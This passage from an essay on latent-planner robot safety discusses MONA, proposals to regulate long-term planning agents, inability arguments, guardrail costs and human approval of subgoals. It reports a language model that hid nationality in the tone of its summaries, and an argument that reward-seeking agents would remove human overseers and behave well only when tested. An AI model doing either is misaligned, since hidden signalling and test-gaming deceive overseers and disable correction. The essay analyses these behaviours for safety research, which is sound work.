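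An agent trained with MONA is unlikely to find a good strategy that its overseer would not recognize. The team's example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. MONA also does not prevent individual steps that are harmful. The team does not recommend it for today's systems.

The approval must not depend on real outcomes either. In another test, a language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided whether to grant the loans. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries when the team based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy.

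Heath replaced the ideal approval with learned approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have learned too little. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety when an agent rarely completes its task, because more training could make it better at the task, at cheating, or at both. A low rate of drastic actions by a stalled robot is weak evidence for the same reason.

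Boxed Myopic AI and MONA restrict what the agent is rewarded or trained to pursue. Under their assumptions, a better search or a more accurate world model gives the agent no new reason to carry out the plans they are meant to prevent. Cohen and colleagues argue that their agent would keep doing its task even if it became omniscient. A stalled planner still scores every plan by how close it gets to the final goal. It fails only because it can't find a plan that reaches the goal, so an improvement that lets it find one also removes the protection.

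### Regulating agents that plan far ahead

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also treat long-term planning as dangerous. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy proposal in *Science*, they argue that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Such agents are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan seems to serve a goal better over a long time.

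They argue that an agent that maximizes its reward and knows that people may withhold it has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it gets the chance. Other long-term planners can have similar incentives. Testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. In the interview, Cohen said that giving an agent a real opportunity to escape is too risky, while an agent that recognizes a fake one can behave well until the test is over. Cohen added that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, and that the rules should be relaxed when someone does.

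A hierarchical planner such as HWM fits the definition in form, at least over the length of a household task. But it fails about a third of pick-and-place trials, so it is far from the capability the proposal targets. The point about testing doesn't apply to it either, because its score measures only the distance to a goal image and wouldn't improve if it behaved differently during a test. The proposal is therefore no reason to ban today's latent planners, but it does suggest that developers should record a large increase in how far ahead a system can plan as a change in its risk.

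Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, accepts the danger but disagrees with the *Science* proposal about how to decide which agents to regulate. The only specific criterion Osogami finds in that proposal is the amount of computation used in training. Many agents gain much of their planning ability from computation they do while running, so a training threshold can miss them.

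Graph Anchors let LeWM, a latent planner, reach much more distant goals without further training. A rule based on training computation would treat the planner as the same system before and after this change.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. The simplest version of the rule allows sequences of T actions once experience has shown that sequences of T − 1 actions have very low risk. A regulator can count actions without observing everything the agent affects.

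This rule would suit a robot that needs many steps to prepare something drastic. However, it assumes developers have already excluded individually harmful actions, but a robot arm can break a vase with one ordinary push. Risk can also rise suddenly from one step to the next. In the gate example, the robot's first step to the left does nothing, and its second opens the gate.

Longer planning can also make a flawed score more dangerous. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which studies agents built on language models, warns that stronger planning may amplify unintended behavior when the measure of success imperfectly reflects what people want. Latent distance is such a measure, because damage that barely changes the image can have little effect on it.

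### What an inability argument needs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe several kinds of argument that developers of advanced AI could make. The simplest is an inability argument, which is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, regardless of its intentions or supervision.

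Developers have since applied this idea to specific dangers. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether language models could evade oversight and reason about their own circumstances. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. Such arguments can stop holding as models improve. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

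Someone might similarly argue that a robot that stalls can't do harm that requires a long plan, because it can't carry one out. This argument would be convincing only if the robot remained unable to carry out long plans across tasks, after modifications, and when users help it.

The share of failed runs that end in a stall ranges from none to all, depending on the task and the planner. Even among the drawer tasks in the HWM experiments, the flat planner always failed at some and always succeeded at others. Anyone arguing that a planner is safe because it can't carry out a harmful action would have to know in advance which kind of task that action resembles.

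The flat planner failed all 50 pick-and-place trials with a cup, but its true success rate could still be well above zero. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 7.1% for that rate. However, repeated trials of the same situation always had the same outcome, and counting each of the ten situations only once raises the upper limit to about 31%.

The chance of at least one success also grows with the number of attempts. On the longest LIBERO-Long tasks, flat V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 7.9% of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 56%. Repeated attempts from the same position are usually not independent, but a robot that works all day starts from many different positions.

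A longer horizon, nearer targets or a different score can get a stalled planner moving again without changing its world model. Some of these changes need little enough computing power to run on an ordinary laptop.

This matters especially when developers publish the trained networks, as they have for LeWM and several other planners. The planning horizon is a setting in the program that uses the network weights, not part of the weights themselves, so anyone who downloads them can change it. The developer can't take the weights back if someone later finds a way past the stall. An inability argument for an openly released model would therefore have to cover every planner that people could reasonably be expected to attach to it.

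One additional image, showing the gripper at the object, raised the flat planner's success rate from 0% to 80%. A user can provide such an image without technical skill or bad intentions. Someone who wants a stuck robot to finish its job might do so without considering what else the next step involves.

The stall doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions. A narrower inability argument could work if it rested on physical limits. If an arm's motors can't exert enough force to break a certain window, no planner can make the arm break it by pushing. The argument would still need to account for tools and falling objects.

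### Developers want to remove the limit

Stalling makes robots less useful, so nearly everyone who works on latent planners has a reason to eliminate it, which makes it less likely to last as an accidental safeguard. The HWM team presents hierarchy as a practical way to extend planning "beyond short, greedy behaviors". It also describes the remaining decline on longer tasks as a gap that better world models and planning should close.

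This aim predates the current systems. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun, then at Meta, proposed stacking JEPA models so that the upper levels plan over longer periods in less detail. He called this design H-JEPA. Zhang and colleagues reused the name for their 2026 planner, and HWM follows the same general idea. LeCun also proposed a way to build limits into the planner's objective.

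### Guardrail costs

In LeCun's design, the planner minimizes a cost with two parts. The designer sets the first, the intrinsic cost, and training can't change it. The second is a trainable "critic" that estimates future intrinsic cost, so harm beyond the planning horizon can still affect the current choice. LeCun later used "guardrails" for fixed cost terms that keep a system safe.

For a latent planner, such a cost could take the form

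C(a) = E(a) + λ Σ h(ẑₜ)

where E is the distance from the predicted final state to the goal, ẑₜ is the predicted state at step t, h estimates the harm in that state, and λ sets how much harm counts against progress. The sum covers every step, so the planner also takes account of damage on the way to the goal.

The right penalty depends on the planning horizon. Suppose again that the robot at position 2 wants to reach position 5 and can break the gate or open it harmlessly with the lever at 0. Now every plan that breaks the gate receives a penalty. If its predictions are exact, the robot needs the following penalties to leave the gate intact.

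| Planning horizon | Penalty needed | What the robot does instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1 | stays |
| 2 | at least 2 | stays |
| 3 | at least 3 | stays |
| 4 | at least 3 | stays |
| 5 | more than 2 | goes to the lever |
| 6 | more than 1 | goes to the lever |
| 7 | more than 0 | goes to the lever |

With a horizon of 1, breaking the gate brings the robot only one position closer, so a small penalty is enough to prevent it. With a horizon of 3, the same plan reaches the goal, so the penalty has to outweigh the whole gain. From a horizon of 5, the benefit of using the lever starts to fall within the planning horizon, and the necessary penalty falls again.

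A penalty of 1.5 would protect the gate at horizons of 1 and 6, but not at horizons of 2 to 5. An engineer who tested the robot at the shortest horizon, where it stays put, and then lengthened the horizon slightly could cause it to break the gate. A strict rule that rejects any plan with predicted damage avoids the need to match the penalty to the horizon, though it may leave the robot with no acceptable plan except to stop.

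Either version depends on the world model predicting the damage. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed set of training data. A guardrail cost can't penalize a plan for breaking a vase if the predicted latent state shows the vase intact.

### Supplied subgoals as a point of human approval

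Requiring people to supply subgoals may have provided more safety than the stall itself. In the first V-JEPA 2-AC trials, people had to imagine each intermediate stage of pick-and-place and make an image of it. They did this to help the arm succeed, but it also gave them a chance to notice a harmful stage. Someone who must supply an image of a broken gate before the robot can pass through is likely to consider whether the gate should be broken.

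This arrangement resembles MONA in that the person provides the foresight and the program optimizes only the next short stretch. Farquhar and colleagues consider approval safest when the overseer approves actions that would help carry out the overseer's own plan. A person who makes subgoal images also lays out a plan they understand. However, MONA uses approval to train an agent, while a subgoal image directs a planner that has already been trained.

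The images were clearly an incomplete safeguard. They showed where things should end up but not how the arm should get there, so a person could approve a harmless picture and the arm could still hit something. The Meta trials also switched from one image to the next on a fixed schedule, so nobody had to confirm the change.

Planners that find their own subgoals remove even this informal check, because the person approves only the final goal. HWM does somewhat worse with its own subgoals than with manual ones, but people may accept that loss to avoid preparing an image for every task. As predicted subgoals improve, developers will have less reason to keep a person involved unless they value the check itself.

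### Whether people could inspect the subgoals

HWM could in principle restore the check, because a separate network called a decoder can turn its subgoals into pictures. For the robot arm, the team trained the decoder to reconstruct camera images from the latent states of the frozen encoder. The pictures appear in the paper as illustrations, and the planner doesn't use them. A developer could show each picture to a person and let the arm move only after the person approves.

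Approving every subgoal would be difficult because, on the real arm, HWM plans again after every action and may choose a new subgoal each time. A task of 18 actions could require 18 approvals, whereas the Meta trials used two subgoal images and a final goal image. People who have to approve nearly identical pictures every few seconds are likely to stop looking closely. The program could keep an approved subgoal until the arm reaches it, but then it would be slower to correct a bad one.

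The pictures may also be misleading. The decoder learned from latent states of real camera images, while a subgoal is a prediction and may differ from any real state. Some decoded subgoals are blurred, but according to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the predictions often still preserve coarse features such as contact or the direction of movement. That can be enough to guide the arm but not to show a person whether a glass is cracked or a finger is in the way. For the mazes, the team decoded only the agent's position, so a person would see a dot on a map.

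Even a sharp, accurate picture would show only a state. In the blocked-drawer task, a picture of an open drawer would look like a reasonable next step, but pursuing that subgoal led HWM to pull the drawer against the cup. A better check would show the subgoal together with the predicted movement and expected contact forces, and would require approval only when a plan enters a new stage or involves an object the person didn't mention.

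Inspection can therefore replace part of the safeguard that supplied subgoals provided. A person can reject a visibly bad idea but no longer has to work out the route. Recognizing a problem in a plausible-looking picture is harder than leaving the problem out of one's own plan.

### What to monitor instead

The planning radius is a better basis for decisions than the number of stalls, because it measures how far the planner can get. A developer could measure it before release and again after every change to the world model, score, search, targets or recordings. RS-JEPA's radius grew more than sixfold as the team added upper levels to the same basic world model, an increase that a test of the basic model alone would have missed.

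The radius is usually defined as the distance at which half of the attempts succeed, which is too lenient for rare but serious harm. A developer could also report the distance beyond which fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent trials, all of them failures. The trials would need to start from varied situations, because repeating one situation 300 times reveals little about the others.

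Tests should also compare success with and without supplied subgoals. A large gap means that the planner can already carry out the movements and lacks only the intermediate targets. On pick-and-place, flat V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo both failed every trial without a subgoal, so that test alone could not distinguish them. With a single subgoal image, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials, while Octo reached only 20% for the cup and 10% for the box.

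Neither measure detects direct damage, so developers need to count collisions, excessive force and displaced objects separately, in failed runs as well as successful ones. They should also record how often people helped the robot, since a success rate that includes unreported help overstates what the robot does alone.

Explicit limits on actions offer protection regardless of how far ahead the robot plans. A controller outside the planner can cap speed, force and the size of each movement, keep the arm out of certain areas, and pause it after a set number of actions until a person agrees to continue. Kim and colleagues' parking system shows that checking every planned movement can even improve success.

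These limits also need maintenance. Farquhar and colleagues consider it sensible to restrict agents to low-risk actions, but note that this works best in well-understood environments, where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to achieve the same result. An engineer may be able to list the dangerous movements in a fenced factory cell. But in a kitchen, the same gentle push can close a drawer or knock a pan of hot oil off the stove, so the limits must account for what the arm is touching.
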